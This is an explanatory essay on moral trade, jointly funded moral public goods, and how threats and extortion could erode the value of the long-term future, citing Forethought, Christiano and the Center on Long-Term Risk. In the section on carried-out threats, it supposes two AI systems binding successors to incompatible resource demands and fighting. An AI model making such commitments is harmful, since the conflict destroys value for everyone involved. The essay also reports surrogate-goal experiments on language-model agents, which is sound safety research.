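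Pelc argues that moral trade works best when people hold intense views on one issue and are nearly indifferent about others, because they can then concede things that matter little to them. His example is a vegetarian who avoids proprietary software for a year while an open-source advocate gives up meat. Political polarisation makes such pairs harder to find, because opinions on diet, religion, guns and taxes all line up with party. A pluralistic future with many unrelated causes would therefore offer more opportunities for trade than one with two camps that disagree about everything, even if the two futures had the same population.

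But similarity doesn't always prevent trade. Annie and Bob may both want to feed the poor, and could agree to spend less on rival temples and more on that. Moving resources towards a shared goal is a different kind of deal from building a hybrid, and many groups can join it.

### The case for larger gains

Forethought's doubts about linear views depend on the assumption that very particular ideals can't be combined without many extra resources. Trade might add more than this suggests, because different ideals could share most of the resources they need. Many people's ideals involve societies of complex minds, which all need energy, memory, somewhere to exist and protection from disasters, whatever their members value.

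Suppose a fraction c of the resources each ideal requires goes to things every group needs, and the rest goes to things only one group needs. A society that fully meets N ideals then takes c + N(1 − c) times as many resources as one that meets a single ideal. If the groups use all their resources to build such societies, each gets 1/(c + N(1 − c)) of its maximum.

| Number of equal groups | Each alone | Half the cost shared | 90% shared | 99% shared |
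|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 91% | 99% |
| 10 | 10% | 18% | 53% | 92% |
| 100 | 1% | 2% | 9% | 50% |

Two groups do better by cooperating than by splitting resources if their resource needs overlap at all. If ten groups have 90% of their needs in common, each can get more than half of its maximum, so the future is mostly-great on all ten views. A hundred groups would need about 99% in common. The model also assumes that nobody objects to what the others add. It fits people who want rich civilisations with different cultures, but not a hedonist whose ideal is a tiny computer in permanent bliss, because such a computer needs no culture or habitat and so would share few needs with anything else.

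Linear groups could also gain without any hybrid good if some resources suit one group better than another. Suppose two kinds of star system are equally common. One group gets 1 unit of value from each system of the first kind and 0.25 from each of the second, and the other group gets the reverse. If each group takes half of each kind, both get 50% of their maximum. If each takes all the systems of the kind that suits it better, both get 80%. Forethought lists different natural resources among the reasons for trade that would remain, but doesn't say how much they would differ in value. Advanced enough technology might let people turn almost any matter into whatever they wanted, which would shrink this gain.

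The same example shows that the N-fold limit depends on how groups divide resources at the start. If each group began with only the systems that suited the other, both would have 20% of their maximum, and exchanging everything would raise them to 80%, a fourfold gain with two traders. But this gain mostly makes up for a bad initial division, and equal shares of each kind of system would already have avoided much of the loss.

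Few published replies directly address how large these gains are. In the 2026 essay, Forethought responds by looking beyond hybrids to goods that everyone values a little. In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill still thinks trade combined with partial moral agreement is the most likely way to get close to eutopia, even though linear preferences may spread.

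### Four ways to measure success

"Trade would bring enormous gains" can be true while the future remains poor. Forethought separates four quantities:

- Possible gains: how much groups could gain if trade had no costs or obstacles, and how much of this they achieve.
- Realised gains: how much all the groups gain, each by its own values, from the trades they make. One way to measure this is to ask how many extra resources each group would have needed to do as well without trade.
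- Gains to the correct view: how much better the world becomes, on the correct view, because its supporters trade.
- Final value: how good the world is on the correct view once all trading is over.

Final value is what ultimately matters, but someone who doesn't know which view is correct also has a reason to care about realised gains. One can be large while the other is small. Ten equal groups with linear views, one of which is correct, could each triple their value with a hybrid that scores 0.3 on each view. That is a large gain, but the final value would be only 0.3, well short of mostly-great. If supporters of a correct linear view already control 45% of resources and buy another 6% from people who are easily satisfied, their gain is small, but the final value is 0.51.

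Gains from trade can go unrealised even if contracts are perfect, because someone may agree that a deal would improve the world and still refuse it on principle. Forethought mentions people who think that carbon offsets do good but that buying them is wrong.

Trades between other groups can also lower the final value. Suppose that supporters of the correct view hold 20% of resources, and two other groups hold 40% each and use them in ways that are 30% as valuable as the best use. The world is then worth 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44. If the two groups instead agree on a hybrid that they both prefer but that is only 10% as valuable on the correct view, the world is worth 0.28. Ord admits that moral trade can harm outsiders in this way. He thinks the harm is very unlikely to outweigh the benefits if people of all views take part, partly because many trades will please outsiders too. He also expects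 most people's moral views to cluster near the correct one, if there is one, so improving the world by their standards would usually improve it by the correct standard.

That is a good reason to expect trade to improve the world on balance, but a much weaker reason to expect a mostly-great future, since people whose values are close to correct may still miss the best uses of resources. Pelc notes that even if every possible moral trade took place, each trader would still prefer a world where everyone shared their beliefs. Someone who likes raspberries is better off if the neighbours prefer blueberries, because they can swap, but Victoria would rather Paul cared about animals and needed no payment.

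## Can groups pay together for what they all value a little?

When Annie and Bob agree to spend less on rival temples and more on feeding the poor, they are funding a moral public good, something each of them values no matter who pays for it. In Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026), Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor argue that such deals can bring very large gains to people with linear preferences, who benefit least from hybrid goods.

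### An old argument about charity

Forethought traces the idea to Milton Friedman's *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962). Friedman wrote that the sight of poverty distressed him, and that its relief benefited him equally whether he or someone else paid. People might therefore all be willing to contribute "provided everyone else did". He thought public pressure could provide that assurance in a small community, but that this was much harder in a large, impersonal one. Hochman and Rodgers developed the point in *Pareto Optimal Redistribution* (1969).

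The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave these goods their name. In *Moral public goods* (2020), he imagines a kingdom with a million peasants and a thousand nobles, in which each noble earns as much as 10,000 peasants. Welfare rises with the logarithm of income, so a dollar does 10,000 times as much for a peasant as for a noble. Each noble cares as much about their own welfare as about all the peasants' combined, and so cares a million times less about any one peasant. Giving a peasant a dollar is therefore worth only 10,000 ÷ 1,000,000 of a dollar, or one cent, to a noble. But if a tax takes a dollar from every noble, the peasants receive a thousand dollars, which each noble values at ten dollars.

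The nobles would accept a tax even though none of them would give that much voluntarily. Christiano puts the tax at 90% of income, shared out equally. A commenter on *Moral public goods* worked out that the highest rate the nobles would accept is 1 − r/R, where r is the number of peasants per noble and R is how many times richer a noble is than a peasant. With Christiano's numbers, that is 1 − 1,000/10,000, or 90%. At that rate the nobles only break even, and they would most like a rate of about 45%. As the commenter pointed out, the size of the tax depends heavily on the numbers in the story. With a billion peasants per noble, and nobles a billion times richer than peasants, the nobles would accept no tax.

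The example covers a wide range of people, although another commenter suspected that it works only for those just charitable enough to support redistribution but not charitable enough to give anything themselves. Nobles would support some tax if they cared about each peasant at least one ten-millionth as much as about themselves, but would give on their own only if they cared at least one ten-thousandth as much. The second threshold is a thousand times the first because a thousand nobles would pay together. In general, the ratio between the thresholds equals the number of contributors, so the range is far wider in a population of billions.

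A third commenter doubted that donors want poverty to end for its own sake, since countries seem to make little effort to coordinate on aid compared with pollution, infectious diseases or arms control. The commenter later acknowledged overlooking the World Bank and the target for rich countries to give 0.7% of national income. If the doubt is right, people may share fewer moral goals than their donations suggest, leaving less for them to fund together.

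### A million galaxies

In Forethought's simple case, a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill their galaxy with simulations of themselves ("self-sims") or with something everyone values, such as civilisations of happy people ("consensium"). Each person values a galaxy of their own self-sims a thousand times as much as a galaxy of consensium, and sees almost no value in anyone else's self-sims.

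If they act separately, everyone chooses self-sims and gets 1 unit of value. If they all switch to consensium, each gets

1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000 units.

If N people each value spending on a shared good m times as much as spending on their private one, an agreement to contribute equally gives each of them N × m times the value of what they gave up. Cooperation matters when m is between 1/N and 1, because someone with m above 1 would fund the shared good alone, and below 1/N even a perfect agreement isn't worth making.

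Consensium is formally a hybrid good that scores 0.001 on every view, so the same formula applies. But people only have to find something that a million of them already want a little, rather than design one thing that nearly fulfils a million ideals. The gain can therefore be huge even though the result is poor by each person's own standards. Someone who wants self-sims above all would ideally fill all million galaxies with them, which would be worth a million units, so the deal gives them a thousandth of their maximum.

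However, if the correct view is that consensium is the best use of resources and self-sims are worth almost nothing, the deal takes the future from a value near 0 to a value near 1, even though nobody gave consensium much weight. This possibility is why the argument matters for whether a fair, pluralistic future would capture most of the value it could.

### How to spend $100 trillion

Forethought's fuller model adds ordinary needs. Each person's utility is

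u = √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g,

where x is what they spend on basics such as food, shelter and personal luxuries, y is what they spend on their own self-sims, and g is what everybody together spends on consensium. Total wealth is $100 trillion and there are ten billion people.

The benefit from one more dollar of basics is 1/(2√x), which falls as x rises and reaches 0.025 when x is $400. Beyond that point, a dollar brings more benefit when spent on self-sims, so a single person who controls everything spends $400 on basics and the rest on self-sims. They buy no consensium, because a dollar of it is worth only 5 × 10⁻¹² to them.

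If the ten billion people have equal shares of $10,000 but can't coordinate, each makes the same choice on a smaller scale, spending $400 on basics and $9,600 on self-sims.

Now suppose they all agree to match one another's spending on consensium. Each dollar a person puts in then comes with a dollar from everybody else, for a total of ten billion dollars. That is worth 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10⁻¹² = 0.05 to each person, twice as much as a dollar of self-sims. It is also worth more than another dollar of basics once 1/(2√x) falls below 0.05, which happens at $100. So each person spends $100 on basics and $9,900 on consensium.

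| Who decides | Basics | Self-sims | Consensium | Utility of a typical person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person controls everything | $400 | nearly $100 trillion | $0 | 0 |
| Equal shares, no coordination | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 | 260 |
| Equal shares, coordination | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion | 505 |

The gain from coordination here is a little less than twofold. The thousandfold gain in the galaxy example comes from the numbers used there, and linear preferences alone don't guarantee a gain that large.

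In the fuller model, a dollar of self-sims is worth 0.025 ÷ (5 × 10⁻¹²) = 5 billion times as much as a dollar of consensium, so cooperation is worthwhile only when more than five billion people take part. Because the preferences are linear, the change is abrupt. With 4.9 billion equal owners, nobody would want to fund any consensium, but with 5.1 billion, they would put about 98% of their wealth into it.

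Forethought thinks ratios of a few thousand or a few million are quite plausible, and a few billion somewhat plausible. These are guesses about the wishes of people who don't exist yet. If they are roughly right, whether thousands, millions or billions of people share power could determine whether anyone funds the shared good. Above the threshold, how selfish people are matters much less, since someone who values the shared good a thousandth as much as their private projects may spend as much on it as someone who values it a tenth as much.

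### Why contracts don't stop free-riding

In the coordinated outcome, each person would do even better by keeping their own $9,900 for self-sims while everyone else paid. Economists call this free-riding. Sellers can sometimes limit it by excluding people who don't pay. For example, harbour fees may once have paid for lighthouses, because the ships that entered the harbour got most of the benefit. But exclusion doesn't work for a flourishing distant civilisation, because people who didn't pay for it can still be glad that it is flourishing.

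Forethought at first hoped that superintelligent AI would make voluntary contracts work. But even an unbreakable contract doesn't give anyone a reason to sign it. An assurance contract is meant to supply one by taking effect only if enough people sign. If everyone who values the good must sign, nobody can free-ride, but one refusal stops the contract from taking effect. Even if each of a million people independently had a 99.999% chance of signing, all of them would sign only about once in 22,000 attempts.

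A contract that needs only 90% of people to sign survives some refusals, but then most signatures aren't decisive. Forethought models this with N people who each decide, without knowing what the others will do, whether to pay $1 if at least a share q of them signs. Let m again be the value of the shared good relative to the private one, and let X be the number of other people who sign. People are indifferent between signing and not signing when

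Pr[X = qN − 1] × (mqN − 1) = Pr[X ≥ qN].

The left side is the chance that a person's signature is decisive, times their net gain if it is. The right side is the chance that enough others sign anyway, so that the person's dollar buys nothing. With 1,000 people, m = 1% and q = 90%, each person signs with probability of about 89.5%, and the contract takes effect about a third of the time, even though it would bring each signer $9 of value for $1.

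Larger populations help, because the gain grows in proportion to N while the chance of being decisive falls only with the square root of N. Even so, among 100 million people, an even chance of success would require a gain of roughly $3,800 per dollar. Forethought finds that the contract succeeds 99% of the time if m is 0.1%. If m is 0.001%, each signer would gain $900 for each $1 paid, but Forethought puts the chance of success at 0.001%, although solving the equation gives about 0.1%. In the model with ten billion people, the gain is less than $2 per dollar, so such a contract would have no realistic chance.

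Other voluntary schemes have similar trouble. A dominant assurance contract pays signers a little if it fails, but people may still free-ride in the hope that it will succeed without their money. Quadratic funding needs outside money to match donations. Forethought also cites a proof by Saijo and Yamato (2010) that, for some classes of one-shot schemes, no voluntary design guarantees that everyone will contribute to a good from which nobody can be excluded. Schemes with several rounds, where people can see who paid before, might do better, but Forethought has explored them less.

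Advanced technology may also let people avoid paying by changing their own values. If a designer will offer the contract only to people who value the good, anyone who expects this has a reason to make themselves stop valuing it. The others would then pay for the good that person originally wanted. Since everyone has the same incentive, everyone may do this, and there would be no deal. The designer could promise in advance to include everyone who had ever valued the good, but people could try to change their values before the designer made that promise.

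### Taxes and norms

For these reasons, Forethought prefers taxation. It favours spreading power widely while keeping one government, or a few, able to tax people and spend the money on goods they vote for. It therefore warns against futures where individuals have complete control over their own resources, or where there are millions of independent states that nobody can force to contribute. Christiano's post illustrates the problem with division. If people in rich countries cared equally about themselves, their country and the world, each country acting alone might send 10% of its redistribution abroad, even though everyone would prefer a joint commitment to send 50%.

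*Liberalism Forever* (2026), a reply to the work on better futures, also expects democratic institutions to keep supplying public goods and committing to peaceful redistribution in the far future. It recommends adapting existing liberal institutions instead of inventing radically new ones. Forethought and its critics hold similar views on taxation, at least.

The drawback is that governments coerce people into paying for goods they don't value, and may leave a minority's favourite goods unfunded. In the model above, a tax that produced the coordinated outcome would take 99% of everybody's wealth, leaving someone who placed no value on consensium with $100 of basics and nothing else they wanted. Christiano's argument for redistribution supports taxes of only about 30% to 70%, because in his example welfare has diminishing returns and a moderate tax captures most of the benefit. Economists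 are still working out how moral motives affect voting. López-Cantor (2025), in *Individual Morality and Inequality*, compares the politics of a society whose members have moral concerns about a public good with one whose members don't, and argues that such concerns affect support for taxation as well as voluntary giving.

Social norms are gentler, but Forethought is fairly pessimistic about them. Social pressure probably works best in communities of hundreds or thousands of people, which is too few for goods that need millions of contributors. Norms also develop without a plan, so they may promote arbitrary goals, and they are hard to renegotiate if the punishments are too harsh.

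A norm could at least aim for the right amount of funding. Christiano (2020), in *Distributed public goods provision*, suggests that each person give 100 times what it would be worth to them if the good received 1% more funding. Let G be the total funding, and let bᵢ be what one more dollar of funding is worth to person i. A 1% increase is worth 0.01 × G × bᵢ to that person, so they give G × bᵢ. All the gifts add up to G only if the bᵢ add up to 1, meaning that the last dollar is worth one dollar to everyone combined, which is the condition for efficient funding. People who ignore the norm can't make those who follow it worse off by joining the community. But the norm doesn't remove the temptation to give less.

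Taxes and norms may also depend on each other. Some economists explain tax compliance by enforcement, while others see a strong state as a collective arrangement in which citizens pay willingly in return for public goods. Muñoz-Sobrado (2025) considers taxpayers who ask what would happen if everyone acted as they do. If enough people reasoned this way, a government could fund shared goods with less enforcement.

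### Cooperation without contact

A more speculative proposal changes what people take into account when they choose. Under causal decision theory, people judge an act by its effects, while under evidential decision theory they judge it by what they should expect to happen given that they chose it. The two theories can lead to different choices when other people reason in similar ways, because someone's decision to cooperate is evidence about what similar reasoners will do, even if it can't influence them.

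Evidential cooperation in large worlds, or ECL, applies this idea to a universe or multiverse that contains huge numbers of distant agents. Some of them may be aliens beyond the reach of any signal. If a person spends a dollar on self-sims, they should expect many similar reasoners elsewhere to do the same, but the others' self-sims are worthless to them. If they spend the dollar on consensium, they should expect those agents to put a dollar into it too, and they value all of it. The multiplier is roughly

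(correlated agents who share one's consensus values) ÷ (correlated agents who share one's private values),

with each agent weighted by how closely their choices correlate with one's own. Forethought suggests that the multiplier could exceed 10³⁰. Weak correlations could be enough if there are many agents. With the preferences in the ten-billion-person model, a correlation of 1% would make consensium the better choice if more than 500 billion such agents existed.

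ECL would remove free-riding, because someone who decides not to contribute should expect similar agents to do the same. It would also work no matter who held power on Earth, so even a dictator with weak moral concerns would have a reason to fund the shared good. But a person who accepts causal decision theory has no reason to take part, and nobody knows how many distant agents exist or how closely their choices correlate with ours. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor disagree about how large the multiplier is, because agents who reason alike may also tend to share private values.

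Under the proposal, people would also set aside most of what is distinctive in their own morality. A commenter on *Acausal normalcy* concluded that, if ECL is right, there is one best compromise morality for everyone, and a person's own values should affect their actions only slightly.

### When preferences aren't linear

The case for coordination is more robust than the case for spreading power widely. Forethought checked several other kinds of preference and found that coordination never reduced spending on the shared good, while spreading resources among more people sometimes did. The first row of the table repeats the model's result from above, and the other rows give illustrative numbers for Forethought's cases.

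| Preferences | One controller | Many owners, no coordination | Many owners, coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: the model above | 0% | 0% | 99% |
| Both goods taper off: √x + 0.1√g, 100 people | 1% | 0.01% | 50% |
| Private wants stop at 1 unit: min(1, x) + 0.001g, 100 people, 1,000 units | 99.9% | 90% | 90% |
| Fixed share of 5% for the shared good | 5% | 5% | 5% |

In the second row, a single controller soon gets little from more private spending and moves on to the shared good. When a hundred people split the same resources equally, each is still far from the point where private spending brings little benefit. Equal division is then the worst arrangement for the shared good unless people can coordinate, in which case it is the best.

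In the third row, the controller funds more of the shared good than the hundred people do, because every additional owner has private wants that come first. Coordination doesn't help, because a hundred people who each value the shared good at a thousandth of their private wants still prefer to satisfy those wants first. This exception makes a large difference only if satisfying everybody's private wants would use up much of the total.

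Fixed shares are the most troubling case, because many people seem to behave this way. When they learn that a charity does far more good per dollar than they had thought, they rarely give a much larger share of their income. Coordination that makes the shared good ten billion times cheaper doesn't change how much such a person spends on it. If the correct view is linear and people devote 5% of resources to the best use, the future is worth about 0.05 plus the value of their private projects, however they divide power.

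Forethought shows how a person could come to act like this by modeling their selfish and moral sides as two bargainers of equal strength, each with diminishing returns. Their compromise always splits the budget in the same ratio. But the model assumes that the moral side cares about how much the person gives, not how much of the shared good exists, so it is hardly a model of public goods. If the moral side instead had linear preferences and the selfish side had logarithmic ones, the moral share would grow with wealth.

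Christiano has a different explanation for small, steady donations. If people gave only for the consequences, most would have to value their own welfare either more than ten million times as much as a stranger's or less than one per cent as much as everyone else's combined. He finds neither believable. He thinks people give to end poverty much as they chip in for a local park, because they want to do their part in a shared project. If so, today's giving is weak evidence of how much people would vote to spend together.

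Forethought's theoretical arguments for linear preferences concern moral value, and they give nobody a reason to want endless copies of themselves. If private wants taper off and moral ones don't, a single controller would also eventually fund a moral good, but might have to be extraordinarily rich first. If the people in Forethought's model cared only about basics and consensium, a lone controller would spend $10²² on themselves before buying the first dollar of consensium. With ten billion people cooperating, each would spend $100 on themselves first.

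### Would people fund the right thing?

Suppose that people spend 99% of all resources on a shared good, and that the correct moral view is linear in resources. If the shared good is a fraction e as valuable as the best use of the same resources, the future achieves about 0.99 × e of the value it could. It is mostly-great only if e is above roughly one half. Pooling resources can therefore overcome selfishness and still not produce a mostly-great future, if the shared good is mediocre.

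If moral realism is true, there is some reason to hope that e would be high. Many people may care at least slightly about whatever is impartially best, which would make it one of the few things that appeals to almost everyone. Cooperation requires only that slight concern from each person, whereas Forethought's earlier doubts about whether people would act on the correct view were largely about whether they would care enough.

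But people may prefer to cooperate with a smaller group. Forethought's example is a nationalist who values a unit of self-sims at 1, a unit of benefit to their nation at 0.01 and a unit of consensium at 0.0001. One billion of the world's ten billion people share their nationality. For every unit each person contributes, a deal among the billion is worth 10 million to each of them (1 billion × 0.01), while a deal among all ten billion is worth only 1 million (10 billion × 0.0001). So the nationalists will fund their nation. By their standards, this is better than a universe of self-sims, but it may be little closer to what is best.

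A shared good also has to be specific enough for people to agree on what to build. Suppose the million galaxy owners all say they value wellbeing, but divide into a thousand equal camps over which kind, and no camp sees value in another's choice. Each camp then has a thousand members who value their shared good a thousandth as much as their self-sims. Pooling multiplies the value each member gets by 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, so they gain nothing from it.

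Groups might pay together for things that are worthless or harmful. Forethought imagines people cooperating to punish wrongdoers excessively, or to leave vast regions of space as nature reserves, when their private spending would have done a little good. It doesn't expect this to be the main effect, because most people's values don't directly oppose one another. For someone who doubts that there are moral facts, the result of paying together should be good if their values after reflection would be close to most other people's, but is less certain if they expect to be in a minority.

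Humans might also agree on too narrow a good, since they may especially value the wellbeing of human-like minds even if other kinds of mind could get more joy or fulfilment from the same resources. Cooperation with distant aliens under ECL could correct for this, because a good that appeals to very different minds is more likely to be what is truly best. But Forethought adds that the civilisations able to cooperate this way may mostly share a taste for what helped them reach that stage, such as survival, growth and knowledge, whether or not those things are valuable in themselves.

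## How much value could threats and deliberately created harms destroy?

People who can make binding deals with one another can also make binding threats. In Forethought's example, Bob cares a great deal about animal mistreatment and Alice doesn't care about it at all. Alice commits to mistreating a large number of animals unless Bob hands over resources, which she will use for things he considers worthless. Bob loses the resources if he hands them over, and the animals suffer if he refuses and she carries out the threat. Either way, Bob will probably think the world would have been better if Alice had never existed.

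That comparison distinguishes a threat from a trade. Victoria and Paul, who exchanged vegetarianism for donations to the poor, were both glad they had met. Alice gets nothing out of mistreating animals and would have left them alone if Bob hadn't cared. If Bob pays, resources merely change hands, but if he refuses and she carries out the threat, both end up worse off.

*Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that extortion has the same payoff structure as haggling over the gains from a trade, since both sides prefer some payment to the worst case. The two differ in other ways, such as what a victim's response signals to people who might make threats later. To recognise a threat, you have to know what the other person would otherwise have done. Ord's worry about people who take up meat-eating in order to be paid to stop is a small example of this problem.

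Alice could also threaten to destroy something Bob values, or to withhold a benefit she could provide using few resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry less about these threats, because threatening to create a harm usually gives more leverage for the same resources.

### Paying up and holding out

Giving in to threats can greatly reduce the future's value even if nobody ever carries one out. Suppose the correct view is linear in resources, its supporters hold 55% of all resources and use them ideally, and everything else is worth nothing. The future is then worth 0.55. If other groups extort a fifth of the supporters' holdings, it is worth 0.44 and is no longer mostly-great. Forethought suspects that people with the correct view would be less willing to threaten others, in which case they would lose resources to extortion without gaining any from it.

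If the victims hold out and the threats go ahead, resources that could have produced goods produce bads. Let b be the share of all resources that people spend on bads, and let w be the harm a unit of resources does there, relative to the good it does in its best use. If people use everything else ideally, a linear view gives

v = (1 − b) − w × b.

If 5% of resources are spent on bads, and bads count ten times as much as goods, the value is 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45, just below the mostly-great line. If bads and goods counted equally, it would be 0.90.

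| Weight of bads relative to goods | Share of resources on bads that cuts value to 0.5 | Share that makes the future no better than extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 50% |
| 4 | 10% | 20% |
| 10 | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 1% |

The weight w can be high if suffering matters more than happiness, or if bads take fewer resources to produce than goods. If suffering matters twice as much as happiness and takes a fifth of the resources to create, w is ten. MacAskill's draft estimate is that someone unsure which moral view is right should weight bads roughly four to ten times as heavily as goods.

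The table optimistically assumes that people use the remaining resources perfectly. If they achieve only 0.6 of the possible value, and bads count ten times as heavily as goods, then spending slightly under 1% of resources on bads would reduce the future's value to 0.5. Even unlikely threats can halve the expected value. Suppose bads count a hundred times as heavily as goods, and there is a 10% chance that 5% of resources go to bads and a 90% chance of a perfect future. The expected value is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (0.95 − 5), or 0.495.

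Even capable bargainers could carry out a threat that hurts both sides. Anthony DiGiovanni describes one way this could happen in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), a research plan for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent the worst suffering that advanced AI could cause. Two AI systems each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource, and neither can check what the other has done until both have committed. Their demands add up to 120%, so they fight. Each could have promised to back down if the other had made an incompatible demand, but then the other would have had a reason to demand more. Unbreakable commitments make moral trade easier, but they also make this kind of conflict possible.

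A fixed policy of never giving in to threats should discourage threats from people who know about it. But a commenter on *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, the forum copy of DiGiovanni's plan, points out that someone may commit to a threat before learning of the policy. Refusing then ensures that the harm happens.

### How each type of view fares

Forethought combines the problem of threats with its classification of moral views. It assumes that carried-out threats use a small but meaningful fraction of future resources, then asks what would follow if people could prevent them. Views that use joint aggregation subtract bads from goods before applying a ceiling, unlike views that use separate aggregation.

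| If the correct view has | Some threats carried out | Threats prevented |
|---|---|---|
| A ceiling, joint aggregation, bads not much heavier than goods | Mostly-great future likely | Reached through trade |
| A ceiling, joint aggregation, bads much heavier | Unlikely | Reached through trade |
| A ceiling, separate aggregation, a floor at least as far from zero | Unlikely; worth zero at most | Reached through trade |
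| A ceiling, separate aggregation, no floor or a far lower one | Unlikely; probably worse than extinction | Reached through trade |
| No ceiling (linear), bads not much heavier | Uncertain; plausible if the view combines well with others | Not reached |
| No ceiling (linear), bads much heavier | Unlikely | Not reached |

The third row is zero or less because a vast civilisation would probably produce enough goods to reach the ceiling and enough bads to reach the floor, which would cancel out. The linear rows do poorly even without threats because trade between linear views would probably add little. An unusually compatible linear view could still do well, so "not reached" in the last column is a little too strong.

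The last column is also too optimistic about separate aggregation. When the ceiling is low, one star system's worth of bads can spoil a vast future, and people could produce that much without any threats, by punishing wrongdoers cruelly or neglecting digital servants. On these views, ending extortion would secure a good future only if almost all other bads disappeared too. Under joint aggregation, a future can contain far more bads and still be good, so those results are more reliable.

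The weight the middle column deserves depends on how many threats people would carry out, and nobody has a good estimate. Forethought says there is very little public writing on threats, partly because learning about the subject can make threats more likely, and admits that it has "not particularly dug into this issue". It still concludes that preventing such threats is worth considerable sacrifice, since most of the views it considers do badly if people carry out their threats.

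### Would a ban hold?

Laws could forbid threats, and most legal systems already punish extortion and blackmail. Many also let people out of contracts they signed under duress. But MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the law sets a high threshold for what counts as extortion or duress. For example, Bob may lawfully ask Alice for money because he will otherwise be sad, even if his sadness distresses her. MacAskill and Moorhouse take such gaps as a sign that it may be very difficult to draw an objective line around value-destroying threats.

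Threats are hard to identify because doing so requires knowing what someone would have done with no prospect of being paid to stop. One farmer might keep animals in misery because it is cheap and another because a neighbour might pay her to stop, but a court would see the same conditions in both barns. Lawmakers could avoid the question of motive by banning the harm itself, which should work for torture and other things that nearly everyone condemns. It works less well when only one group considers something harmful. If a religious community regards shrines to a rival god as an abomination, somebody could build them purely to extort money from it, but a ban would also take them away from sincere worshippers.

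Forethought is also unsure whether a legal system that reliably prevented threats would be stable and acceptable to everyone. A group that cares only about its own territory is hard to threaten from outside and could gain from threatening others, so it has little reason to agree to a ban. Groups that care about what happens everywhere would gain the most from one.

### Making carried-out threats less harmful

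Another approach reduces the damage when bargaining fails, without changing the bargaining itself. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob instructs the AI agent that handles such threats for him to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting her way. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing.

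The new aim is called a surrogate goal. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term a year later. For it to work, Alice has to believe that the agent really cares equally about both outcomes. She also needs a slight reason to prefer the harmless threat, so Bob can make his agent a little less likely to give in to the harmful one.

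Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could behave this way, using 101 scenarios that each paired an ordinary threat with an equally costly threat to burn money. Instructing the model to do so worked poorly. Training it on examples worked much better, as did a procedure that used separate prompts to detect a threat to burn money, rewrite it as an ordinary threat and respond to the rewritten version. This three-step procedure had the fewest side effects on the model's other behaviour. The training experiments used GPT-3.5, an old model by 2026, and the agents could only give in or refuse. The tests measured how the target of a threat responds, not whether a real threatener would trust it to respond that way.

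In the example where 5% of resources go to bads, perfect surrogate goals would lead people to burn those resources instead, and the future would be worth 0.95 instead of 0.45. But Alice would extort as much as before, so surrogate goals don't help people with the correct view who lose their resources by giving in to threats.

They belong to a wider class called safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how parties bargain that leave every party at least as well off, however they would have bargained without the change. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, illustrate them with the game of Chicken, in which each player can dare or swerve and disaster follows if both dare.

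| Choices | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9 each | −2 each |
| One dares, the other swerves | 5 and 1 | 5 and 3 |
| Both swerve | 3 each | 4 each |

Under the agreement, the players write "dare" or "swerve" on paper and commit to a prearranged response to each result. If both write "dare", they clash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve, for an average payoff of −2. The other results use a move called "concede", which gives one player 8 and the other nothing. Nobody would concede unprompted, but conceding creates a surplus that the winner can share.

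Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the incentives are unchanged and the players should choose as they would have in the original game. Both can accept the agreement even if each is sure the other would have swerved. With that same belief, both would see a plan to take turns daring as a loss. This argument depends on people playing games with the same structure in the same way, which is a reasonable assumption but hard to check for bargains nobody has yet faced.

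Sauerberg and Oesterheld also let players destroy some of their own payoff, pay each other, or sell an outsider a contract whose value depends on the result. With the outside contract, some safe improvement exists in essentially every game except those where the players' payoffs always add up to the same total. In randomly generated games, payments between players made improvements much more common and larger. But random games are a poor sample of real conflicts, and rivals with very different values may have no currency they both want.

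DiGiovanni describes another version, in which two sides bargain exactly as they otherwise would. If they fail to agree, they honour the outcome of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) calls the general method renegotiation. Each side's program keeps its original demand, but if the demands clash, the programs switch to an outcome that is better for both.

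These agreements make everyone better off if everyone joins, but a party may still hesitate because less harmful conflict could encourage the other side to demand more. To prevent this, DiGiovanni suggests that each side demand only what it would have demanded if the other had not taken part. The parties might also insist on different improvements and end up bargaining over those. Early decisions could also make these agreements impossible. For example, if developers forbade an AI to change its values without human approval, and a war then killed everyone who could approve, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but is not nearly certain that they will.

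### Futures judged by their suffering

The scale from extinction to the best feasible future is a poor fit for the views of people who care mainly or only about preventing suffering. If only suffering counts, no future can be better than extinction unless it reduces suffering that would otherwise have continued, for instance among wild animals or on other planets. If humanity could never do that, the best feasible future would be worth 0, and there would be no value to capture a share of. People with these views would instead ask how much suffering a fair pluralistic future would contain.

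Dividing resources gives little protection to people who object to what happens in other people's shares. Trade protects them better. Forethought points out that if most people care little about digital minds' welfare, and improving it is cheap, the minority who do care can pay for large improvements. But anyone known to pay for less suffering is also an attractive target for threats to create it. A single ruler would have nobody to bargain with and so no need to make such threats, but nothing would stop a cruel ruler from creating suffering anyway.

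MacAskill takes risks of astronomical suffering seriously but tentatively gives more priority to making good futures better. He expects people to create bad things less often than they miss chances to create good ones, and he thinks it is hard to find ways to reduce these risks. He notes that this difficulty has led many people working on them to conclude that they are "clueless" about what would help.

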